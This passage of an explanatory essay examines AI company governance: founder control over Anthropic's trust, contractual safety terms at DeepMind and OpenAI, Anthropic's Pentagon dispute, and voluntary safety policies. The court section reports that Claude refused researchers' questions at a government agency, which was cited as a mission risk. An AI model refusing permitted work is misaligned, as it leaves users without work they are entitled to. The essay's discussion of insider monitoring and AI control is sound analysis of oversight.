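NPR does not say whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority. If it does, the seven founders could win the shareholder vote by themselves once they agreed. There is good reason to think it does not. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard, discussing this clause with NPR, spoke of the founders and employees joining forces to "neutralize" the trustees' rights, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Neither would need to mention employees if the founders could win alone. Employees' Class E shares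 vote only on limited matters, and ending the trust is probably one of them. The founders' shares carry 50.1% of the vote on "general" matters, which suggests that the 50.1% does not apply here.

On that reading, the founders need a lot of support. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven founders add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 9% of the company at the end of its first trading day. NPR estimates that employees hold $232 billion of equity, or about 13%. Together, the two groups own less than a quarter of Anthropic. Their share of the votes would be higher, because Class N shares normally carry no votes and Class E shares give employees votes that largely match the stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi thinks the founders and employees do not need outside investors' support. If the extra votes are not enough, they would also have to persuade some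 large funds.

Timing also protects the trustees. A listed company usually needs a month or two to prepare the documents for a contested shareholder vote, give notice and hold the meeting. In the example, the tests would be nearly complete by then. The founders could end the trust in time to prevent the next delay, but probably not this one. However, if their 50.1% does count and the charter lets them vote in writing instead of at a meeting, they might need only days.

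Fried and Reiter's May 2026 assessment needs revising in light of the new clause. They preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because investors could remove Anthropic's guardians. Investors can no longer do so on their own, even if they all vote to end the trust, because any one founder can refuse. But if the founders agree to end it, they now need only a simple majority of shareholders, which is easier to obtain than a supermajority.

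### A safeguard that also threatens

Fried and Reiter favour a termination clause because trustees nobody can dismiss may use their power recklessly. The clause also makes it easier to raise money, since investors know somebody can stop trustees who are wrecking the company. Without that assurance, Anthropic might have had to give investors more say elsewhere.

Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could use the same clause in a fight over whether a very advanced model was safe enough, which is the kind of dispute Anthropic created the trust for. Gadinis says the trustees can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because they "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors.

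Both assessments can be correct, because the founders and shareholders may be unable to tell a reckless trust from a prudent one. The unanimity requirement helps protect prudent trustees, because they need to convince only one founder. Suppose each founder has a 10% chance of siding with the trustees and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses to end the trust is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But the founders left OpenAI together and have worked as a close group ever since, so they are likely to agree far more often than if they decided independently. If all seven always think alike, the chance falls to 10%.

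The nominating committee's veto over the seventh director probably matters more than the termination clause. The founders must be unanimous and win a public vote to end the trust, but they need only control the committee to keep an unwelcome nominee off the board. Outsiders might never learn that the committee had rejected anyone.

### When the founders leave

The trust should become stronger as founders depart. Once Class F expires, nobody will hold a fixed majority of the general vote, and thezvi expects the trust to effectively run the company. According to The Standard, the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder could replace only about a third of the directors each year.

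Staggered terms could also slow the trustees down. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Voting against a safety test would be unlikely to count as cause. If Anthropic's charter makes no exception for Class T, the trustees could lose the power to quickly remove their own appointees just as their influence over other matters grew.

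Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. If someone not bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so the public would be relying on the directors the new holder elected.

### No public disagreement so far

The trust is not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management on anything. The closest it has come to a test was the 2026 decision to hold back the Mythos model, and Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders were "aligned" on it. The trust did not get in the way of caution, but the decision doesn't show whether the trustees would have insisted on caution if the founders had wanted to release the model.

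The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. They may have changed decisions in private, had no reason to object, or deferred to founders who know far more about the technology. Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees' job are consistent with more than one of these explanations. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, spoke of helping the company navigate a changing world when Anthropic appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

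Of the trustees, Shah comes from global health and Richard Fontaine from national security. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All four are experienced and have reputations of their own, which should make them harder to intimidate. But none is an AI safety researcher, unlike Christiano, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In a dispute over whether two more months of tests would cut a risk by 0.1 points or 0.01, they would need expert advice from somebody who does not report to the founders.

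## Do contracts with owners, partners and customers protect safety commitments?

A company's leaders can often change its internal rules, but they need the other side's consent to change a contract. A safety promise might therefore last longer in a contract than in a policy or a bylaw. DeepMind's founders sought such promises when they sold the company to Google. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to its most advanced technology, and Anthropic restricted what the US military could do with its models. Of the three, only Anthropic is known to have refused to give up its terms when the other side objected, and the government then barred it from Pentagon work.

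### What DeepMind obtained from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to press reports, Google agreed to create an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, later said that the sale terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses. Neither company has published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how long they were meant to last or what the founders could do if Google broke them.

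The founders could hardly enforce the terms once they worked for Google. Hassabis would have had to sue his own employer while it paid for his researchers and computers. Google set up the ethics board but did not publicly name its members.

The founders evidently found these terms inadequate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years trying to make DeepMind more independent, with a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Their talks with Google ended that year without an agreement. Google had little reason to agree, because it already owned DeepMind and had been covering its losses of several hundred million pounds a year. The founders' bargaining power had been greatest before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

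As the owner, Google also decides how DeepMind is organised. In 2023 it merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, which made it hard to tell which technology was still DeepMind's. In August 2026 it moved DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Google's public pledge on weapons was easier to drop than the 2014 sale terms, because it was not a contract. In 2018, after staff protested against a project to analyse military drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025 without needing anyone's consent. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. He may have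 had good reasons to change his mind, but he was the person best placed to insist on the sale terms.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. This agreement would be very hard to reconcile with the ban that Hassabis described, if that ban still covered Google DeepMind's models. Nobody is known to have sued over the agreement. Two DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over Google's military work in October 2026, but they were not parties to the sale and had no right to enforce its terms.

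Their departures drew attention to a clause in some British employees' contracts that banned them for life from criticising Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the lifelong part for new hires but did not amend existing contracts. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a legally protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety. It is doubtful that disclosing a broken promise from 2014 would qualify, and an engineer who discovered one might well say nothing.

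### OpenAI's AGI clause

OpenAI negotiated from a stronger position when Microsoft first invested in 2019. Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it accepted a clause some of its executives considered "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism. The clause let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once the board determined that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that the clause was meant to keep a world-changing technology from being controlled by one profit-driven company alone.

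The contract's protection depended on what counted as AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, and whether a system that outperforms the average worker but not the best one would qualify.

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the two companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The Decoder put that maximum at around $100 billion for the early investors. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, the same as its target return. The board could make this determination before OpenAI earned the profits, but Microsoft had to approve how they were estimated.

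This test was more concrete than the charter's definition, but it had little to do with danger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would fail the test if it earned little. The test also protected Microsoft, which would lose its exclusive rights only when OpenAI looked able to pay it everything it was due.

The clause may always have been weaker than it sounded. One person told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft would get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This account conflicts with other descriptions of the contract, which the companies have never published in full.

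### How a vague trigger became a bargaining tool

By 2025, OpenAI wanted Microsoft to approve its restructuring and accept less than the 20% of OpenAI's revenue it was receiving. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. Microsoft withheld its approval, and OpenAI refused to drop the clause.

OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of an AI agent that writes software. Microsoft could have sued if it thought the declaration was in bad faith, but Windows Central noted that the case might have lasted a very long time. Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, each favoured the definition of AGI that suited his company. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be the world economy growing 10% a year.

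A simple calculation shows why the vagueness was valuable. Suppose that Microsoft's rights are worth $100 billion and that a declaration of AGI has a 20% chance of being upheld in court (both figures are invented). If OpenAI declares AGI, Microsoft's expected loss is 0.2 × $100 billion = $20 billion, plus the cost of years in court. If Microsoft is sure that OpenAI will declare AGI unless the clause is removed, it should be willing to make concessions worth up to about $20 billion to remove it.

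If the contract had instead named a test that every existing model plainly failed, OpenAI would have had almost no chance of invoking the clause successfully, and threatening to do so would have been useless until a system passed. The vague trigger let OpenAI bargain with the clause several years earlier, however safe its current models were. But OpenAI risked losing in court and antagonising its largest investor if it invoked the clause, so it had good reason to trade the clause for other benefits.

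The companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it supported the restructuring and that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had feared a premature declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

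A panel made sense because judges would struggle to apply the term. However, the same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's verdict would still have affected exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods, but would no longer have kept the most powerful models from Microsoft.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. On 27 April they announced new terms that made both irrelevant. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally. According to SiliconANGLE's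 *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

Under the April terms, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer an expert panel or any formal duty to announce that AGI has arrived.

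The public probably lost less than the clause's reputation suggests. While OpenAI capped its investors' returns, cutting off Microsoft could have left more of the gains from AGI with a nonprofit. After the restructuring removed the caps, doing so would mostly have enriched OpenAI's other shareholders. Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive, so Microsoft cannot become the only outside company with access to the technology.

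But the original clause would also have let OpenAI's board keep a dangerous system away from a partner that wanted to sell it. In the October 2025 announcement, Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models came "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in the April announcement. Neither announcement explained whether Microsoft could use a finished model if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee held it back for more tests.

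### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic began military work before its dispute with the Pentagon. In November 2024 it began offering its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

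The Pentagon then asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. These limits are much narrower than a ban on military use and much clearer than a promise to act safely.

The Pentagon's position also has a reasonable basis. Elected officials are accountable for military decisions in a way that a software supplier is not, and a commander needs to know that a system will work during an operation. But no American law bans fully autonomous weapons outright, so a contract for all lawful uses would leave Anthropic with no say over whether its models are used in them.

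Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. It also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than its own contract.

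The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was invalid under the statute and was also unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic once objected that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The court accepted that lives could be at risk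 if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

The two rulings interpret different statutes, so they do not directly contradict each other. The California court read its statute as requiring a bad motive by the supplier, and did not find one. The Washington court read the other statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, as requiring no such motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required one.

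Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the Washington court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They told the court that companies could not keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon could issue a designation over any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. On 18 November 2026, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). There is no known ruling on the request.

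### What other companies signed

Anthropic's competitors took the military work while Anthropic was in court. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have all made agreements for military use of AI on classified systems, according to a BBC report relayed in *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian site Главком.

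Google's reported terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's. They exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The exclusion depends on what counts as appropriate. If the phrase applies to surveillance too, the contract may allow mass surveillance as long as officials supervise it.

Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned, said that Google seems to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models and little ability to see them. Reuters also reported that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Iranian site Tabnak's *شورش در گوگل بر سر همکاری با پنتاگون*. If Google cannot see a forbidden use and the Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means, the restriction depends on the Pentagon's good faith.

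Anthropic would have faced some of the same difficulty even with the wording it wanted, because a supplier cannot easily check what happens on a classified network. That wording would still have given Anthropic a clear right to object if it learned of a forbidden use, and left officials less room to argue that the use was allowed.

### Did the contract protect the limits, or did the executives?

The contract helped in one respect, because the Pentagon had to ask for broader terms and Anthropic could keep its limits by refusing. If the contract had already permitted all lawful uses, Anthropic would have had to demand new restrictions from a customer already using its models.

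But Anthropic's executives could have agreed to the change at any time, and no one outside the company is known to have had a right to stop them. The limits stayed in place because the executives refused, even though the government was threatening company business worth more than the contract. The refusal may also have helped the company. Many of its researchers joined because of its stance on safety, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR, and some might have left if it had agreed. Still, the executives accepted an immediate, public penalty in return for uncertain benefits.

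Legal scholars Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School give more credit to company structure in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They argue that Anthropic exists mainly to pursue safe AI, so it cannot easily present a controversial contract as serving its mission, while OpenAI can say that the profits will help its Foundation pay for medical research and other good causes. They think this difference may have influenced how the companies responded to the Pentagon.

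They are right that the companies differ in how they can justify a deal, but this difference doesn't explain the refusal very well. Anthropic's purpose under its charter is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and a board could have argued that arming a democracy serves that purpose. Amodei has warned against leaving AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not become a majority until April 2026, after the talks had failed. And Anthropic already had the trust when it made its agreement with Palantir.

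Kreps bases her criticism on that agreement. She asked NPR how working with a company that helps the Pentagon with targeting could count as "AI for humanity". Anthropic can answer that it never promised to avoid military work, and that supporting human analysts differs from letting a machine decide whom to kill. That position is coherent, but Anthropic adopted it after accepting business that another safety-minded company might have refused. Its executives decided both where to set the limit and whether to defend it.

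The earlier work also strengthened the government's case. The appeals court accepted that Claude's continued integration into Pentagon systems created a risk. A company that had never sold to the military would have had much less to lose by refusing, and its refusal could not have disrupted an operation.

### Who can waive a safety term

Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can agree to change it. This works well in ordinary business, where a supplier and a customer normally know their own interests, but badly for terms that mainly protect other people.

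Suppose a cloud provider has a contractual right to insist on the two months of tests in the earlier example. The AI company would gain $2 billion by skipping them. The provider's share of the expected damage is $100 million (an invented figure). If the company pays the provider $500 million to waive the tests, both gain, but the rest of society bears an extra expected loss of $18.9 billion. A court would have no reason to interfere, since the two parties agreed.

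OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft changed in a similar way. The AGI clause had become valuable to OpenAI mainly as something to trade, and the people it was supposed to protect had no part in the negotiation. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, reportedly wanted more independence but depended on the owner they were trying to restrain.

A contract can reduce this problem by giving a named outsider the right to enforce a safety term and the right to block changes to it. The companies should not be able to pay or dismiss that outsider. OpenAI's memorandum with California gives a public official part of this role, although the official can also agree to end it. Neither DeepMind's sale terms nor the AGI clause is known to have given an outsider either right.

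Such a right would probably have done little for Anthropic. The Pentagon is not known to have broken their contract. It used its federal purchasing powers to punish Anthropic for refusing to change the terms, and a private contract offers little protection against that.

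## Do published safety policies bind the companies that write them?

A company's published safety policy sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The company writes the policy, applies it to its own models and can change it without anyone else's agreement, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to drop the AGI clause.

A policy usually starts from a capability threshold, a description of something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Staff test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the policy prescribes safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model. A policy also needs to specify who decides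 whether the safeguards are good enough and who may change the rules.

In the example of the two-month delay, a policy could let managers settle part of the argument at a calmer time. Suppose they agree in January that any model that does too well on a weapons test needs two more months of checks before it goes on sale. In June, with $3 billion at stake, they don't have to argue over whether the checks cut the risk by 0.1 points or 0.01. But someone still has to judge the test results, and the same managers can ask the board to change the rule.

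### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

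Anthropic is not known to have paused under this promise, but it has broken and amended smaller rules. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and left basic techniques out of some of them. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Both changes are defensible, but Anthropic relaxed the first rule after missing it and the second shortly before it had to meet it.

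By early 2026 Anthropic was also finding its thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks later.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it commits to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.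 Even the company's own safety goals are "not hard commitments". In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

Under the rules before the change, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees had no veto, and their appointees were still a minority on the board. There is no public sign that the trustees objected.

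Two months later, version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April, gave the trustees some new powers. They can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and they are entitled to regular briefings. When they must judge a risk estimate, they can now get advice from people who do not report to the founders. They still cannot use the policy to block a release or restore the old promise.

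### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

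The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The charge is serious because Anthropic recruits staff on its reputation for safety. Anthropic could also have made its argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. Either the company had not thought through the most obvious case in which a pause would be expensive, or it had meant the promise to hold in that case and changed its mind.

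In the two-month example, the delay would cost the company only $0.6 billion if every competitor waited too, and it would run the tests without any promise. It needs a promise to make it run them when competitors carry on, but a promise conditional on competitors waiting doesn't apply in that case.

A conditional promise can still change some decisions. If the tests cut the risk by 0.05 points, waiting is worth $0.5 billion to the company and $10 billion to society. A profit-maximising company would then release the model even if all its competitors waited, unless it had promised not to. The promise may also make competitors more willing to wait, because Anthropic has said it will do the same. The promise's effect depends heavily on how Anthropic decides that it is "confident" about competitors' behaviour, since it cannot inspect their safeguards.

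OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses about competitors to their policies before Anthropic did. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

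Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser than OpenAI's. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. A competitor can trigger this clause just by not adopting them, without doing anything reckless. OpenAI's clause is better for outsiders because OpenAI has to tell them when it uses it. But each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

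### The doubling of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this as dangerous because every other risk in the policy could then develop very quickly. A company would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it came to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

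Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computers and time for experiments.

The choice of normal rate also matters because it determines how much progress counts as a doubling. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024. By version 3.4, it was using both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. As a hypothetical example, suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year on average and by 15 in its fastest period. Doubling would then mean 16 points a year if measured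 against the average, or 30 if measured against the fastest period.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small.

The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed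 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

METR then published a broader investigation on 5 November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the models behind it were unreleased.

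Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In a poll on the company's internal chat, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these quick answers very little weight. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate progress, and the earlier years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

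Whether 1.9 counts as a doubling depends on what the pace is compared with. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would have run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. The actual pace was then only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without AI. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives just over 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A reasonable person could have decided either way on the public figures.

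Anthropic relied on forecasts to decide that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces its statements through three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

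This decision was more cautious than the measurements required, and it counts in the policy's favour. Anthropic acted on a forecast, as the policy allowed. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic probably put the news in the prospectus because American securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors on important matters. No comparable law required it to tell the public.

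### What followed from crossing the threshold

Nothing in the policy required Anthropic to pause. It had to carry out its own plans for this threshold, while the stronger measures remained recommendations for the industry:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse of models | Ambitious security research, and internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than outside bug hunters do | A strong argument that theft or misuse would not make even state-backed groups significantly more dangerous |
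| Malicious insiders | Complete records of critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | A strong argument that staff with full access could do little extra harm, with controls that cover even the chief executive |
| Models with dangerous goals | Systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

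Anthropic had already started some of this work, reporting in April that it had launched its planned security research projects. The policy also calls for risk reports on this work, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. After the determination, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, had promised on 5 November to publish a report within weeks on how far the company was meeting its policy and what new precautions it was taking.

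On 9 November, the day before it told investors about the threshold, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. In the technical report for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The release broke no rule. The report was also consistent with what Anthropic told investors, because it concerned a single model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's overall direction.

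Anthropic might have broken a commitment under its 2025 policy, which also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic reached that threshold, it had to have stronger safeguards in place, and it had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without them. The old threshold used a somewhat different measure of progress, so nobody can say for certain that the company would have crossed it. But in February 2026 Anthropic removed the obligation to stop if it lacked the safeguards, and by November it was describing to investors a situation very similar to the one the obligation was meant to cover.

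The threshold is also in tension with the company's business. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by having its AI improve its AI, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. Managers who need this plan to succeed are poorly placed to decide that it has become too dangerous.

METR's researchers saw unreleased results and could publicly disagree with Anthropic's conclusions, which is more than most companies have offered outsiders. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. McCandlish replied that explaining what drives the acceleration would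 help other developers go faster and so make the danger worse. He may be right, but a company hiding an embarrassing number could give the same reason.

### How well companies have kept other promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, research and openness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

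These scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security but no public description of it would score the same as one with no security. Companies can have good reason to keep security details private. Still, a promise that nobody can check is of little use to the public, and the low average shows that most companies had not made their promises checkable.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct. A panel of independent experts grades each company on evidence the institute collects. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and the grades depend on what its panel considers adequate, so the ranking of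 companies is more informative than the letter grades.

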